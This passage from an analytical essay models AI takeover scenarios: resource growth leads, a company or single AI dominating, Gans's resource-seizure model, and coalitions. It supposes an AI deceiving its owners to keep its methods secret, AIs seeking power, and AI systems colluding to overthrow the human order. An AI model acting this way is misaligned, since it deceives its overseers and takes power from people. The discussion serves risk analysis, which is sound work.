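| 7 months (American over Chinese models) | 1.5 times | 5 times | 128 times |

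At today's speeds, none of these leads would be decisive. If resources doubled every month and a seven-month lead didn't shrink as growth sped up, the leader would have over 99% of the two rivals' combined resources. If instead most ideas were shared and the lead shrank in proportion to the doubling time, it would fall to about 18 days, and the leader would still have only 1.5 times as much as its rival.

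### A company or a single AI as the leader

A company can refuse any sale that would help its rivals, whereas a country has to stop thousands of its own firms from making such sales. But a company starts with much less. Davidson supposes that the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It also has to fight off competition lawsuits and government intervention.

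Davidson then supposes that the company has $1 trillion of factories and machines, that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, and that a rival will catch up in nine months. If the company's physical capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. But he estimates that just after human-level AI, doubling would take about a year. At that pace, the company would need 8.6 years to match the rest of the world, even if nobody else built anything.

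Davidson later decided that the calculation should start after AI has rapidly improved its own software, because the company would then have much better AI to design its machines. This makes success more plausible, though he still considers it unlikely. Recent data support his caution, since no model after GPT-4 has stayed at the top of the public index for a hundred days. However, the index may miss a company that keeps its best system private.

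A company run by a single AI could guard its secrets more easily because fewer people would know them, leaving fewer for spies to bribe or rivals to hire. However, the AI's weights contain almost everything it has learned, so stealing them would give a rival much of the company's expertise, which stealing a human firm's blueprints would not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if well-funded attackers can steal a leader's weights, competitors can keep catching up, provided they can run and improve the model.

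An AI that only directs a company's capital may also have owners who want to sell its work to customers who could copy it. The AI would have to persuade or deceive the owners to keep its best methods secret.

### When resources buy the power to take more

An AI might also grow by taking resources from others. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a world in which anyone can seize everything that weaker people own. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1 and writes f(s) for the resources that people of strength s hold. An AI starts with nothing and can spend resources to become stronger. If reaching strength y costs c(y), it ends up with

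∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI gains from becoming a little stronger as long as f(y) is greater than c′(y), the cost of the next small increase in strength. If f(y) is greater at every level of strength, the AI eventually takes everything.

The AI also has to pay for each increase in strength with what it has already taken. Suppose that everyone weaker than y together holds a fraction y² of the world's resources, and that reaching strength y costs 0.3·y. Without starting capital, the AI could never begin, because reaching a strength of 0.1 costs 3% of the world's resources and everyone below that level holds only 1%. This is true even though reaching full strength would cost 30% of the world's resources and leave the AI with the other 70%. The AI would have to start with about 2.25% of the total. As with fixed deployment costs, starting capital can determine whether growth happens at all.

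Seizing resources also changes an AI's share faster than producing them does, because rivals lose what the AI gains. If two AIs have equal resources and one takes a fifth of the other's, the ratio becomes 60 to 40. To reach the same ratio by production, the first AI would have to grow its resources by 50% while the other's stayed the same.

Gans's model leaves out the main obstacles to conquest. In it, a strong enough AI loses nothing by fighting, and weaker parties cannot join forces. The model is therefore useful for showing when gaining power yields more resources than it uses, but not for estimating how likely a takeover is.

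Gans argues that an AI might choose not to seek power. He assumes that it can improve a skill only by building another AI that specialises in it. An AI specialising in power would become stronger than its maker and could take everything the maker had, so a sensible AI would not build one. People face the same problem when they build a powerful AI. Gans accepts that the argument fails if an AI can make itself stronger without changing its goals. It also fails if the new AI reliably shares its maker's goals, as an exact copy might.

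### Coalitions against a leader, and among AIs

Weaker rivals have the most to gain from pooling their resources when growth speeds up with size. Suppose a leader has 40% of all resources and three rivals have 20% each. On Davidson's curve, each rival alone grows half as fast as the leader. If the three pool their resources, they have 60% and grow 1.5 times as fast as the leader. With ordinary exponential growth, pooling would not change their growth rate.

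Kokotajlo doubts that AI developers could pool their research as easily as countries join a trade embargo, because much of the progress comes from a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition could itself gain a decisive advantage. A coalition would also be hard to hold together, since any member could profit by making a separate deal with the leader.

Rivals who cannot outgrow a leader may try to stop it by force. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that states will consider sabotage and military attacks if they fear that an opponent's AI will make them subservient. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. If an AI's or country's resources doubled every year relative to everyone else's, it would still have only 11% of the total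 three years before it reached half. Everyone else would have plenty of time to notice and far more resources to act with. Nuclear weapons would protect a small country for longer, because even a rival with a much bigger economy would risk catastrophic losses by attacking it.

Rival AIs might also cooperate with each other against people. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems forming a coalition and overthrowing the human order. Their combined share of the world's resources would then matter more than any single system's. Ten AIs with 5% each would together have half, although none would look dominant. They could also stop undercutting each other's prices, so they would all grow faster.

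Copies of one model might easily cooperate in a takeover if they had the same goals. Systems from different developers would have less reason to trust each other, and people could reward any AI that exposed a plot. A weaker AI would also face the problem Gans describes, because if it helped a stronger one take over, no court or government would be left to make the stronger one share.
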